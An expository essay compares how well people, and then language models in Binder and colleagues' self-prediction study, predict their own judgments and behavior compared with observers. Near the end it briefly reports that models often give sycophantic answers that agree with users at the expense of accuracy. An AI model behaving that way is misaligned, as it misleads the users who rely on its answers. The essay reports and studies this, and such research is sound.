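In 1982, Kraut and Lewis studied what influences people's judgments of others, and asked naive observers what they expected the influences to be. Subjects' reports correlated .42 with the measured influences, accounting for about 18% of the variance. When Kraut and Lewis statistically controlled for the observers' expectations, the correlation fell to .15, and the reports accounted for only about 2% of the remaining variance. Subjects could have gained this small advantage by noticing patterns in their own ratings.

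MacCoun ran an experiment with 146 psychology students to test that explanation. Subjects read 32 short descriptions of people, covering every combination of five traits: gender, intelligence, attractiveness, outgoingness and political views. They rated how much they would like each person, and then how much each trait had influenced their ratings. Each observer was paired with one subject, read the same descriptions in the same order, and heard a recording of the subject giving each rating. Reported and measured influence correlated .37 on average for subjects who reported immediately and .34 for observers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

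However, each of these correlations rests on only five traits, so they varied widely from person to person. Given this variation, the difference of .03 is compatible with a true self-advantage between about −.14 and .20. The task also suited observers, because almost anyone could have guessed the students' average preference for attractive and outgoing people, and observers could consult their own reactions to the same descriptions. MacCoun recommended that later studies use factors with surprising effects.

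### Choosing homes and films

About forty years later, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison with more judgments per person and a better model of how people choose. Each subject made 100 choices, either between pairs of rental homes or between pairs of real films. A table described each option on nine attributes, such as a home's size and the traffic nearby, or a film's plot and dialogue. Subjects had to wait seven seconds before choosing, and those who chose films later watched the trailer for one of their choices.

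The researchers had to estimate weights from choices instead of ratings. In their basic model, a person values a home by multiplying each attribute by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose she puts a weight of .75 on size and .20 on kitchen quality, and each attribute runs from 0 to 1. The largest home with the worst kitchen is then worth .75 to her, and the smallest home with the best kitchen is worth .20. The probability that she chooses the larger home is

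P = 1 / (1 + e^(−c × (.75 − .20)))

where c measures how consistently she follows her own values. If c is 0, she chooses at random, and if c is 4, she chooses the larger home about 90% of the time. A computer program finds the weights and the value of c that best fit all 100 choices.

Many people take shortcuts, so Morris and colleagues also fitted models with simpler rules. A person might base her choice on a single attribute, give equal weight to every attribute she cares about, or consider only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. Only about 40% of the subjects seem to have used the full calculation. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone did, which probably led researchers to misjudge how much people knew about their choices.

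After the last choice, subjects reported how much they had cared about each attribute. The correlation between reported and estimated weights averaged .80 and .86 in two studies of homes, and .57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had an easier task, because they used just one attribute and only had to name it. Without the people who used just one attribute, the averages were still .75, .82 and .52. When the researchers described the home task to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted an average correlation of .44. Only three predicted .80, and nobody predicted more.

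Subjects were less accurate about their shortcuts. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified which of six methods they had used, compared with 17% expected by chance. Accuracy about both weights and methods varied greatly between subjects, from near perfect to worse than chance. Subjects who rated themselves as more insightful on questionnaires were not reliably more accurate.

To compare subjects with observers, Morris and colleagues followed Nisbett and Wilson and a 1987 study by Gavanski and Hoffman. They recruited 300 observers for each task and, after excluding careless participants, kept 212 for homes and 209 for films. Each observer saw all 100 pairs of options that one subject had seen, learned which option the subject chose, and had to click on it. Observers knew from the start that they would have to explain the subject's choices, and they earned a bonus for accuracy. Subjects had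 neither the advance notice nor the bonus.

The subjects still did better. Observers' correlations averaged about .63 for homes and .32 for films, so the self-advantage was .17 for homes and .25 for films. For homes, subjects' reports explained about twice as much of the variance in the estimated weights as observers' reports did, and for films five times as much. Subjects were also 24% to 35% more likely than observers to identify the correct method. With more than 200 people in each group, the advantage in reporting weights is much too large to be due to chance.

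### Learning from one's own choices

These results count against the simplest version of Bem's explanation, in which a subject notices that she keeps picking large homes and concludes that size matters to her. Observers who watched the same choices could have made the same inference, and the bonus makes it less likely that they weren't trying.

But the observers saw all the data that the computer program used to estimate the weights, namely the options and the choices, so an observer who could do the same calculation would have scored perfectly. The self-advantage here is over ordinary people, who can't keep track of nine attributes across 100 choices. It suggests that subjects had an easier way to learn their weights than watching and calculating.

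That easier way could be inference rather than direct access. A subject knows which choices she found hard, which row of the table she looked at first and which home she nearly picked, none of which the observer saw. If she remembers always checking the traffic first, she can infer that traffic mattered to her. That knowledge would be privileged even though she inferred it.

She may also have known her tastes before the study began. Someone who has spent years in a cramped apartment can say that she cares about size without remembering anything about the 100 choices. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole advantage. Subjects who reported more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, although they had more past choices to learn from. Observers who resembled their subject in traits such as age and income were no more accurate either, although people with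 similar backgrounds might be expected to have similar beliefs about their own tastes.

The evidence from experience is useful, but the comparison of backgrounds is a weak test, because two people of the same age and income can easily disagree about kitchens. Asking subjects for their weights before they make any choices would be a more direct check. If those answers matched the choices as well as the reports given afterward did, subjects would only need to know their own tastes to report accurately.

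Morris and colleagues suggest changing the weights people use in their choices during the study, in a way they wouldn't expect. Subtle visual cues can do this. A subject who correctly reported the change could hardly be relying on what she already believed about herself. But she might notice the change in her own behavior, so the researchers would still need observers who saw the same choices.

### Attention, delay and kinds of factors

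Subjects in the 2025 study were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. This may have helped them, but the study had no group without the instructions. MacCoun compared three groups. He told one to attend carefully to how they formed each judgment and warned them that they would have to explain it. He asked the second to think aloud and gave the third no special instructions. Among subjects who reported immediately, accuracy averaged .47 in the attentive group, .28 in the think-aloud group and .34 in the third group, but these differences were not statistically significant. Observers paired with the attentive subjects averaged .48, so even if attention improved the subjects' reports, it gave them no advantage over the observers.

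Delay should matter if people report from memory. In 1980 Ericsson and Simon argued that people can report thoughts still in short-term memory, but later have to rely on whatever they stored. MacCoun thought this might explain why people did so badly when they looked back over two months of moods. In an experiment published in 1980, the psychologist Peter White found that people who reported right after each judgment were more accurate on three of five factors than people who reported a week later. But *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalyzed his data and found no evidence that memory of the process had improved the reports. MacCoun's own subjects averaged .37 immediately and .33 after about a week, so the direct evidence that a short delay matters is weak.

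The kind of factor may explain more of the difference between the studies of moods and homes. In the home task, a table listed every attribute, and a subject could decide to rely on size and then remember that decision, whereas people don't decide to let the weather affect their moods. This fits Wilson's later concession about responses that the conscious self causes. Morris and colleagues also accept that people may be less aware of an attribute's influence when the attribute isn't listed in a table.

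In a second experiment, Wright and Rip led some subjects to rely heavily on factors that people usually ignore. Their reports tended to be less accurate than those of subjects whose judgments followed conventional priorities, as we would expect if people fill gaps in their self-knowledge with shared beliefs. But subjects the researchers had asked to report accurately, rather than to make a good impression, still did better than observers.

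Listing the attributes explicitly does not guarantee accurate reports. Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, and also rank the attributes directly. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that had most influenced their choices, compared with about 11% expected by chance. Some of this apparent lack of insight may be measurement error. In simulations, Morris and colleagues found that estimating one person's nine weights accurately required a large number of choices, and they settled on 100. With only 27, a person could name her most important attribute correctly and still not match the estimate.

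## People and observers predicting the same person's memory and behavior

Researchers can only estimate how much weight a person gave each feature of a home, so they can't check her report of those weights directly. Predictions are easier to check, because researchers can compare what the person and an observer each predicted with what the person then does. In these studies, people predicted their own memory better than observers did. They predicted their own everyday behavior no better than observers did, and often worse when the behavior was something to be proud of.

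### The feeling of knowing

Someone who can't name the capital of Chile may still feel sure that she would recognize it in a list. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing, and it seems like a good candidate for direct access to one's own memory. Koriat (1995), in *Our Knowledge of Our Own Knowledge*, describes a common view that people have a special mechanism for monitoring their memory, which detects that an answer is stored even when they can't retrieve it. The alternative is that they infer this from clues, such as how familiar the question sounds or what else they remember about Chile.

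Jameson, Nelson and colleagues (1993), in *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing*, compared people's predictions about their own memory with outsiders' predictions. Their 106 subjects tried to answer general-information questions, then predicted which of the missed answers they would be most likely to recognize. Each subject's results were also predicted by an observer, who had watched the subject try to recall the answers, and by a judge, who knew almost nothing about the subject. A multiple-choice test showed whether the predictions were right. Subjects predicted more accurately than observers, who predicted more accurately than judges.

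With both an observer and a judge, we can separate public evidence from private evidence. In an invented example, we take pairs of questions where the subject later recognizes one answer but not the other, and ask the judge, the observer and the subject to predict which answer the subject will recognize. The judge, who is a description-only observer, predicts 55% of the pairs correctly, the observer 62% and the subject 70%. The observer's extra 7 points over the judge come from watching the subject. The subject's further 8 points come from something the observer didn't get by watching. Without the judge, we couldn't tell whether the observer had learned anything from the subject's behavior or just knew which questions were easy.

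Observers' predictions and subjects' own predictions were both related to three things the observers could see: whether the subject gave a wrong answer or none, how long she took before giving up, and how plausible her wrong answer was. Someone who says "Lima" when asked for the capital of Chile probably knows more about South America than someone who says "Madrid." The subjects may have inferred their predictions from their own hesitations, as Bem would expect, or a half-remembered answer may have caused both the hesitation and the prediction.

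The subjects' lead over the observers suggests that they had information the observers lacked, but not that they could detect a stored answer. An earlier paper from the same group, *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance* (Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues, 1986), distinguishes two senses of privileged access. In the weaker sense, a person knows something that others happen not to know but could have found out. In the stronger sense, she knows something that others cannot know, such as how her pain feels to her. A student who remembers taking geography in high school can infer that she will probably recognize a capital city. Her classmates could make the same inference, but a stranger watching her in a laboratory could not. The 1993 result is therefore good evidence of privileged access only in the weaker sense.

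### Predicting memory from other people's scores

In the 1986 study, 168 students each ranked 12 or 15 questions they had failed to answer by how likely they thought they were to recognize the answer. They then took one of four tests, such as choosing the answer from a list or identifying it as it flashed briefly on a screen. Nelson and colleagues compared each student's ranking with two others drawn from earlier data on other people. One was based on how strongly people who had missed a question felt that they would recognize its answer, and the other on the percentage of people who had recalled the answer.

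To score a ranking, they looked at every pair of questions on which the student's later results differed, and calculated

G = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (all pairs that the ranking put in order)

G is 1 if the ranking puts every pair in the right order and 0 if it does no better than chance. The share of pairs in the right order is G/2 + .5.

| Basis of the ranking | Average G | Pairs in the right order |
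|---|---|---|
| Other people's feeling of knowing | .12 | 56% |
| The student's own feeling of knowing | .28 | 64% |
| Percentage of other people who recalled the answer | .38 | 69% |

The students predicted better than the first ranking, but that ranking reflected other people's feelings about their own memories, which are not predictions about this student. The 1993 study made a fairer comparison by asking observers and judges about a particular person. The students predicted worse than the percentages, which contained no information about them. An observer with the right statistics can therefore predict better than the subject without having met her.

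But among questions of about the same general difficulty, the students' own rankings averaged .34 on the recognition tests, compared with .08 for the percentages. The students seem to have had some personal information that the percentages left out, but to have made too little use of how hard the questions were for everyone. Their rankings also matched other people's feelings of knowing (.41) more closely than they matched the students' own later results (.28), so shared beliefs probably influenced the rankings too.

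A later study, *Predicting others' memory performance*, found that people learning new material predicted their own memory more accurately than other people's. In three experiments, they predicted how well they and others would remember pairs of words, and their predictions about others were still better than chance. The study attributes the gap to the personal ways people learn. For example, one learner may connect two words through a childhood holiday, and nobody else would know that this pair will be easy for her.

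### Four days of recorded behavior

Memory for a word pair depends partly on processes others can't see, but a person's friends can see how much she talks or watches television. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl (2008) asked 61 residents of Austin, Texas, how accurately people can predict 25 everyday behaviors in themselves and in others they know well. On average, the residents still thought people would be clearly better at predicting themselves than people they know well, for every behavior except laughing.

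To test this, the researchers asked 80 students to rate how often they did various things compared with the average person, from much less to much more. Each student also named up to three people who knew them well, mostly friends and parents, and these people rated the student on the same scale. The students then carried a small recorder for four days. It switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, without their knowing when, and produced about 300 usable recordings per student. Research assistants noted what they could hear in each one, such as conversation, music or a television.

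Across the 20 behaviors that the recordings captured well enough, the students' ratings correlated .26 on average with what they actually did, and so did the combined ratings of their friends and relatives. Combining several people's ratings tends to make them more accurate, so the researchers also used just one friend per student and found an average correlation of .23.

The averages hide some large differences between behaviors.

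| Behavior | Students' own ratings | Friends and relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing | .28 | −.05 |
| Watching television | .55 | .39 |
| Talking one-on-one | −.06 | .25 |
| Attending class | .07 | .33 |

The difference for television was not statistically significant. The other three were, but we would expect about one false positive in 20 comparisons. The result for arguing also rests on very few arguments, which the assistants heard in only 0.2% of recordings, or less than one recording per student. The study supports the finding of little overall self-advantage much more strongly than it supports the claim that students know best about any particular behavior.

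The students had an advantage in this comparison because they could adjust their behavior during the four days to fit the ratings they had just given. Many of the friends and parents were also at a disadvantage because they lived elsewhere and knew the student from a different setting. But to rate themselves accurately, the students also had to know how they compared with other people. A student may know exactly how much television she watches and still give the wrong rating because she misjudges how much others watch.

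Although the students scored the same as their friends and relatives, each group knew some things about the students' behavior that the other had missed. The two groups' ratings correlated only .38 with each other. When Vazire and Mehl used both sets of ratings to predict behavior, each accounted for about 4% of the variance, on average, beyond what the other explained.

### Traits that are hard to see and traits that matter

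In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), Vazire went on to argue that people should be better than others at judging their own hard-to-observe traits, such as neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distressed. Friends and other observers should be better judges of traits that people strongly want or don't want to have, such as cleverness, because observers have less at stake than the person being judged.

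Her results largely fit this rule. In an account for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire says that people's views of their own intelligence and looks were almost unrelated to reality, whereas people close to them could tell who was smarter or better looking. Talkativeness and other behavior related to extraversion are easy to see, and self-ratings and others' ratings predicted them equally well, according to *Unique Predictive Power of Other-Rated Personality* (Luan and colleagues, 2019).

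The advantage for inner states is harder to test fairly. Spain, Eaton and Funder (2000), in *Perspectives on Personality*, had people carry a beeper for eight days and rate their emotions each time it went off, four times a day. People's ratings of their own personality predicted these emotions better than ratings by others who knew them did. But the emotion ratings were also self-reports, so a man who habitually describes himself as calm will do so both on the personality questionnaire and when the beeper sounds, whether or not he is calm. Vazire and Mehl used recordings to avoid this problem, but recordings can't capture worries that people don't mention.

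In a later study, Luan and colleagues followed 186 German adolescents from age 12 to 29 and used personality ratings from their youth to predict outcomes such as income, depression and satisfaction with relationships. The participants reported these outcomes themselves, which should have favored their own earlier ratings. This makes it more impressive that parents' and friends' ratings still added information for all five broad personality traits. The parents and friends had noticed something that the adolescents had not reported, though they were not necessarily more accurate overall.

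### Predictions of one's own good behavior

The clearest cases where observers predict a person's behavior better than the person does involve acts the person would like to think they would do. *Feeling "holier than thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) started from the finding that most people expect to behave more generously than their peers. They can't all be right, but the finding doesn't show whether they overestimate their own generosity or underestimate their peers'. The studies in the paper therefore compared people's predictions about themselves and about their peers with what people did. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) gives figures from two of these studies and from a later one about a US presidential election.

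| Behavior | Predicted for oneself | Predicted for peers | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating with a partner in a game | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Voting | 90% | 67% | 61% |

People overestimated their own generosity by 40 percentage points in the daffodil study, but other people's by 13. In the cooperation game, which tempts each player to betray a partner, the errors were 23 points for predictions about themselves and 3 points for predictions about others.

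In the first two studies, the same students made both kinds of prediction, so they had beliefs about people in general that would have improved their predictions about themselves. Two further experiments by Epley and Dunning suggest one reason the students didn't use these beliefs. People readily used information about how often others did something when predicting someone else, but were unwilling to use it when predicting themselves. The students in the 1986 memory study may have made a similar mistake by giving too little weight to how hard a question was for everyone.

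Nisbett and Wilson's subjects explained their judgments with the same causal theories as observers, and so made the same mistakes. The subjects here instead treated themselves as exceptions to a theory that was roughly right. A subject's disagreement with an observer is therefore evidence of better access only if the subject is also more accurate.

Dunning and Emily Balcetis found the same tendency when they described to students an experiment in which a research assistant spills a box of jigsaw pieces. The students said they would be about 90% likely to help, whether alone or in a group of three. They thought that 72% of other people would help when alone and 50% in a group. The actual rates were 50% and 23%, so the students overestimated both their own and others' helpfulness, but correctly predicted that other people would help less in a group. Outsiders who heard about Latané and Darley's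 experiments had not expected such an effect on anyone. The students in the later study may have expected it because they saw both versions of the situation, which probably suggested to them that group size mattered.

The bias also varies between cultures. At a summer school on Mallorca, children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave away many fewer candies than they had predicted a week before. Children from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave about as many as they had predicted. Both groups predicted their peers' behavior accurately. Dunning suggests that the children from collectivist countries put less emphasis on their own will and more on the constraints that everyone faces.

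### The overall rate and the individual cases

A person who overestimates how many good deeds she will do may still know which ones she will do. In another invented example, five students each estimate their own chance of voting, and an observer also estimates each student's chance. Three of the five then vote.

| Student | Voted | Own prediction | Observer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Yes | 100% | 60% |
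| Jon | Yes | 95% | 70% |
| Kemal | Yes | 95% | 52% |
| Lotte | No | 85% | 63% |
| Mei | No | 75% | 55% |
| Average | 60% | 90% | 60% |

The observer gets the overall rate exactly right, while the students are 30 points too high. But in all six possible pairs of a voter and a nonvoter, the voter gave the higher prediction. The observer gave the voter the higher prediction in only three of the six, which is no better than chance. The students therefore have a large self-advantage in telling voters from nonvoters.

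We would miss both differences if we counted correct yes-or-no predictions instead. Everyone's estimates are above 50%, so each would count as a prediction that the student will vote, and the students and the observer would each be right three times out of five.

The two kinds of error also differ in how easy they are to fix. Someone who knows that students overestimate their chance of voting by about 30 points can subtract 30 from each student's prediction, which corrects the average without changing the order. No such correction would help the observer, because his predictions don't separate voters from nonvoters. The ability to tell cases apart is therefore the better measure of whether a subject has information that an observer lacks, both for people and for language models that predict whether they will answer a question correctly.

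*Unskilled and optimistic* describes real people who, like these students, had accurate information about themselves and still made overconfident predictions. Competitive bridge players knew how skilled they were relative to other players and remembered their past results without bias. But they predicted better scores than they got, despite receiving feedback on their predictions after every session.

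But in one of their voting studies, Epley and Dunning found almost no self-advantage on this measure either. Dunning reports that people's predictions about themselves correlated .51 with whether they voted. Predictions by peers who had only five pieces of information about each person correlated .48, so private knowledge seems to have added very little.

The peers, though, were relying on the subjects' reports about their own minds, including how interested they were in the election and how pleased they would be if their candidate won. The near-tie suggests that people can convey in five short answers most of what they know about their own chances of voting, but not that an observer could have learned it without their help. Testing that would require observers who had only a record of the subjects' behavior.

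Biases that differ from person to person can also make self-ratings less useful for telling people apart. If everybody overrates their intelligence by 10 points, the cleverest people still give themselves the highest ratings. But if some overrate it by 20 and others underrate it by 20, the ratings may no longer put people in the right order. Vazire found something close to the second case for intelligence and looks, with people rating themselves too high in some cases and too low in others. People close to them often rated them higher than they rated themselves, so these observers were biased too, but they still put people in roughly the right order. In an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Vazire explains that the motives that distort people's views of themselves don't always make those views more flattering.

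A subject can also predict an overall rate correctly without being able to predict individual cases. Nelson and colleagues point out that someone who knows she has a poor memory may correctly expect a low score, yet have no idea which questions she will get right. She could have learned that her memory is poor from years of forgetting things, and anyone who had lived with her would probably expect a low score too.

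## Models trained to predict themselves against models trained on their outputs

A person predicting her own behavior has usually seen more of it than an observer has. Binder and colleagues removed this advantage in the first large test of whether language models predict themselves better than other models trained on their outputs do. Their study, published in October 2024, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 70B, all since superseded. Three of the four predicted themselves clearly better than other models did, but only on simple questions about short answers.

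### Questions about an answer the model has not given

In each question, the researchers described a prompt and asked about some property of the answer the model would give. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it were given the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and asked for the next country. If the model would have said "Togo," the correct prediction is "o."

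They checked the prediction in a separate conversation at temperature 0, where a model always produces the word it computes as most likely. The model had no memory of making the prediction, so it couldn't change its behavior to match, as the students who wore recorders for four days could have.

The researchers asked about a property of the answer because a model asked to predict its whole answer could ignore "suppose" and just name a country. In other questions, they asked what the first or third word of the answer would be, whether a number would be even, whether a multiple-choice answer would be one of two named options, or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two actions.

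The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so they had to work out both the country and its second letter in a single pass through their layers. The task would be much easier if a model could first write "Togo" and then read off the second letter.

Before any training, GPT-4o predicted 32.6% of these properties correctly, Llama 26.4% and GPT-3.5 16.3%. Always guessing the model's most common answer to each type of question would have scored about as well. The scores were low partly because untrained models refused to answer about half of the questions, which counted as errors. GPT-4o got only 40% of the even-or-odd questions right, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

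Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 questions of this kind, each paired with the correct answer about that model's own behavior. The prompts came from six datasets: Wikipedia sentences to complete, lists of countries, lists of colors, science questions, and two sets of choices about gaining wealth or power. They tested the models on six other datasets, which included story sentences, lists of animals and exam questions. Accuracy rose to 49.4% for GPT-4o, 48.5% for Llama and 37.3% for GPT-3.5.

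The test datasets were new, so the models can't have memorized the answers. But several of these datasets closely resembled the training datasets, so a model trained on lists of countries only had to do the same task with lists of animals. The averages also combine very different questions. After training, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether its answer would be one of two named options about 92% of the time, the second character of its answer 50% of the time, and the third word 9% of the time.

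### One record for two models

The examples alone might explain the improvement, so the researchers also trained an observer on the same number and mix of questions about the subject, with the subject's behavior as the correct answers. If both models rely only on these examples, they should predict the subject's behavior about equally well.

The order of training slightly favored the observer. Training a model to predict itself changes its behavior a little, so the researchers trained the subject first and then trained the observer on the subject's new behavior. Both models were tested on predicting this new behavior, but the subject had learned from its old behavior.

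They also tested pairs of models in both directions, with each model serving as the subject once and as the observer once.

| Model making the predictions | Accuracy about Llama | Accuracy about GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Llama predicted its own behavior almost 17 points better than GPT-4o did, but it predicted GPT-4o's behavior almost 13 points worse than GPT-4o did. If Llama had led on the first task only because it was better at making such predictions or learned more from this kind of training, it should have led on the second as well. GPT-4o was also generally the more capable model, which makes its poor predictions about Llama more striking.

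GPT-4 had a similar advantage, but GPT-3.5 beat its observers by only 0.8 points, a small but statistically significant difference. On new prompts from the six training datasets, GPT-3.5 had no advantage. The researchers suggest that it was bad at the task. It correctly predicted the second character of its own response only about a third of the time, so a more capable observer could make up for having less information about it.

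### Why the observers did badly

The subject's lead would be weak evidence of privileged self-knowledge if the observer had only needed more training data. Binder and colleagues tested this by varying how many examples of Llama's behavior they trained GPT-4o on. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 30.8% with 1,000 examples to 35.2% with 10,000, then leveled off. That is a few points higher than in the main comparison, but still 13 points below Llama's accuracy in predicting itself. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting GPT-4 also leveled off, at 36.2%, compared with 49.6% for GPT-4 predicting itself.

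The wording of the questions was another possible problem, because they referred to "you" even when the right answer depended on another model. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on questions worded with "another model" instead, but its accuracy at predicting GPT-4 rose only from 34.9% to 35.7%.

An appendix to the paper compares each model's predictions with the behavior of every model, not just the one it had learned to predict. The results give a clue to what the observers were doing, because the predictions of all nine models trained to predict another model matched their own behavior better than their subject's. For instance, GPT-4o's predictions about Llama matched Llama's behavior 32% of the time and GPT-4o's own behavior 42% of the time. Llama's predictions about GPT-4o matched GPT-4o's behavior 37% of the time and Llama's own behavior 45% of the time.

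The observers seem to have made the same mistake as Nisbett and Wilson's 40-year-old, who judges a teenager's party by his own tastes. They relied heavily on what they would have answered, despite thousands of examples of the subject answering differently. This produces correct predictions when a model predicts itself, but wrong ones when it predicts another model whose answers differ.

The self-advantage is therefore real, but it doesn't measure how much information was missing from the record. An observer that had learned to set aside its own answers might have predicted the subject much better. The human observers in the study of rental homes also failed to learn everything they could have from the subject's choices. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the related objection that any model will predict itself well because no other model resembles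 it as closely.

The subject might also have memorized facts about itself beforehand. Binder and colleagues reject this explanation because untrained models predicted themselves badly, although the refusals weaken that argument. A better reason is that few texts could have shown how GPT-4o would continue a particular list of animals. They also considered whether the subjects followed simple rules, such as repeating the last item in a list, but a capable observer should have learned such rules from the examples.

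### Predicting probabilities

Besides scoring each prediction as right or wrong, the researchers tested whether the models could predict how often they would give each answer when some randomness was allowed. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character of its answer is then "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%, and a well-calibrated model would predict those percentages.

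They collected 20 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and measured the average gap, in percentage points, between the predicted and actual probabilities. These are the errors for predictions about Llama on datasets left out of training, including the lists of animals.

| Property | Llama, trained on itself | GPT-4o, trained on Llama | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 3.1 | 24.0 | 23.4 |
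| Second character | 8.7 | 21.3 | 23.0 |
| One of two named options | 12.9 | 17.0 | 14.0 |
| Ethical stance | 25.3 | 19.5 | 24.8 |

The result for the second character is surprising because the training examples showed only the most likely answer to each prompt. They did not directly show that a model that usually says "cat" will sometimes say "bear." Llama still learned to predict these probabilities fairly well, while GPT-4o, trained on the same examples, did hardly better than an untrained model.

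This adds some evidence that the subject was using something besides the record. But Llama had no such advantage on questions about its ethical stance, such as whether it would choose the more short-sighted option. On all four properties, GPT-4o's predictions about itself were better calibrated than Llama's predictions about GPT-4o. For ethical stance, the errors were 6.9 points for GPT-4o and 42.4 for Llama.

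### Predicting behavior that has changed

If a model predicts its own behavior by reciting facts it has learned about it, its predictions should go out of date when the behavior changes. To test this, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself on 1,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The answers were to ordinary prompts, none of which asked what the model would say. The training also changed how GPT-4o answered other prompts.

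The researchers then asked the model to predict its answers to prompts on which its behavior had changed. Its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. On yes-or-no questions about its ethical stance, where one answer fit the old behavior and the other fit the new, it gave the new one 76% of the time.

Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers less varied and therefore easier to guess. When the researchers adjusted for this by selecting prompts where the old and new behavior were equally predictable, the figures were almost the same as before, at 36.3% for new behavior and 21.3% for old. GPT-4's predictions also shifted to match its new behavior. Llama's did so less consistently, with 30.4% for new behavior and 19.5% for old. When asked whether its answer would be one of two named options, Llama still predicted its old behavior about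 70% of the time.

These results make it unlikely that the models were just repeating what they had learned about themselves in the first round of training. But they don't measure a self-advantage, because there was no observer. The researchers argue that another model trained on the same 1,000 answers probably wouldn't have changed in the same way. That seems plausible, but an observer who knew that GPT-4o had been learning from Claude might have guessed some of the changes.

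### Where self-prediction failed

The models did much worse when they had to predict something about a long answer. In earlier experiments, Binder and colleagues asked them to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, the length of an explanation, or whether a film review would be positive. Most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer, so the researchers left these questions out of the main comparison. The self-advantage they reported was therefore measured on questions that the researchers already knew models could learn to answer.

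Training on simple predictions also did little to improve other kinds of self-knowledge. The researchers gave the trained GPT-4o the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. They trained a comparison GPT-4o on similar-looking tasks that it could solve from examples in the prompt, without knowing anything about itself. The model trained to predict itself scored 0.48 overall, and the comparison model scored 0.49. The self-predicting model did better on one test, with 0.41 against 0.26, but that test requires a model to predict its own output, as it had been trained to do.

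The training also didn't help GPT-4o predict whether its answers would be correct, or coordinate with a copy of itself by choosing the same option. The trained, untrained and comparison models all scored between 47% and 55% on predicting correctness and on two tests of detecting biases in GPT-4o's answers.

Models often give sycophantic answers, which agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. A practical use for self-prediction would be to ask a model whether a user's opinion has swayed it. For example, if a user says that a Stanford professor chose B, the model could be asked whether it would have given the same answer without hearing that. The two tests of bias detection covered situations like this, and training on self-prediction did not significantly improve GPT-4o's answers.

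This question may be harder because the model has to work out what it would say both with and without the professor's opinion, then compare the two answers. *Would this change your answer?* later compared subjects with observers on questions about what would change an answer, and the subjects did no better than observers trained on the same record.

### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models predict themselves by self-simulation. In their example, a model has to name the second character of its response to "Complete this sentence: Near the summits of Mount." It first processes the sentence as if asked to complete it, and by some middle layer it has arrived at "Fuji" as an intermediate result. Later layers then pick out the second character, and the model answers "u" without ever writing "Fuji."

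Self-simulation would explain why a model can predict answers that appear nowhere in its training data. The model can already produce the answer and only has to learn to extract a letter from it. Self-simulation would also explain why the model's predictions stay accurate when its behavior changes, since the training that changes its answers also changes the simulation.

Self-simulation also fits the observers' mistakes. Suppose Llama would say "Fuji" and GPT-4o would say "Everest." If GPT-4o tries to predict Llama by simulating an answer, it gets "Everest" and predicts "v," its second letter. That prediction would be wrong for Llama but right for GPT-4o itself, as the observers' predictions in the appendix often were. To do better, GPT-4o would have to use examples to learn when Llama's answers differ from its own.

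The models were also less accurate at predicting later words in their answers. GPT-4o predicted 62% of first words, 15% of second words and 9% of third words, and Llama's scores fell similarly. A model normally writes one word at a time, using the words it has already written to choose the next. To simulate the third word, it would have to work out the first two without writing them down. However, later words are probably harder to predict by any method, because small differences early in a sentence can change the rest of it.

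The calibration results led the researchers to suspect that the models simulate a range of possible answers. If a model's hidden states give some weight to both "cat" and "bear," later layers could combine those weights into probabilities for the second letters, "a" and "e." This is speculation, because the experiments tested what the models could predict rather than how they did it.

Other research shows that models can sometimes combine two steps without writing the first one down. To name the mother of the 42nd US president, for example, a model must first identify Bill Clinton. But the second step often fails on unfamiliar questions. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes this to a mismatch between the layers that hold the intermediate result and those that use it for reasoning. A similar mismatch could explain why models need training to extract a letter from an answer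 they can easily produce, though nobody has shown this for self-prediction.

### Introspection or a rephrased question

In the comments on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, the researchers' online summary of their paper, one commenter offered a simpler explanation, arguing that fine-tuning had taught the models to ignore the hypothetical part of the question. When asked for the third letter of the country it would name, a model would just find the third letter of the next country in the list. On this view, the task tests two-step reasoning, much like the question about Clinton's mother.

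The researchers replied that a model can't succeed by treating the two questions as the same, because the answer to one is "Honduras" and to the other is "n." They added that the prediction has to match what this particular model would say, even when other models would name a different country. They also said they weren't claiming the process was sophisticated or involved much self-awareness.

The reply shows that the model has to do more than repeat its answer, but the critic had already allowed for that, since finding the third letter of the next country also takes two steps. In both accounts, the model works out a country and then extracts a letter. They differ over whether it also represents that country as the answer *it* would give, and we can't tell that from the accuracy of its predictions. The observers' tendency to predict their own answers fits the critic's account particularly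 well, because a model that has learned to ignore the hypothetical will answer for itself no matter whose behavior it is asked to predict.

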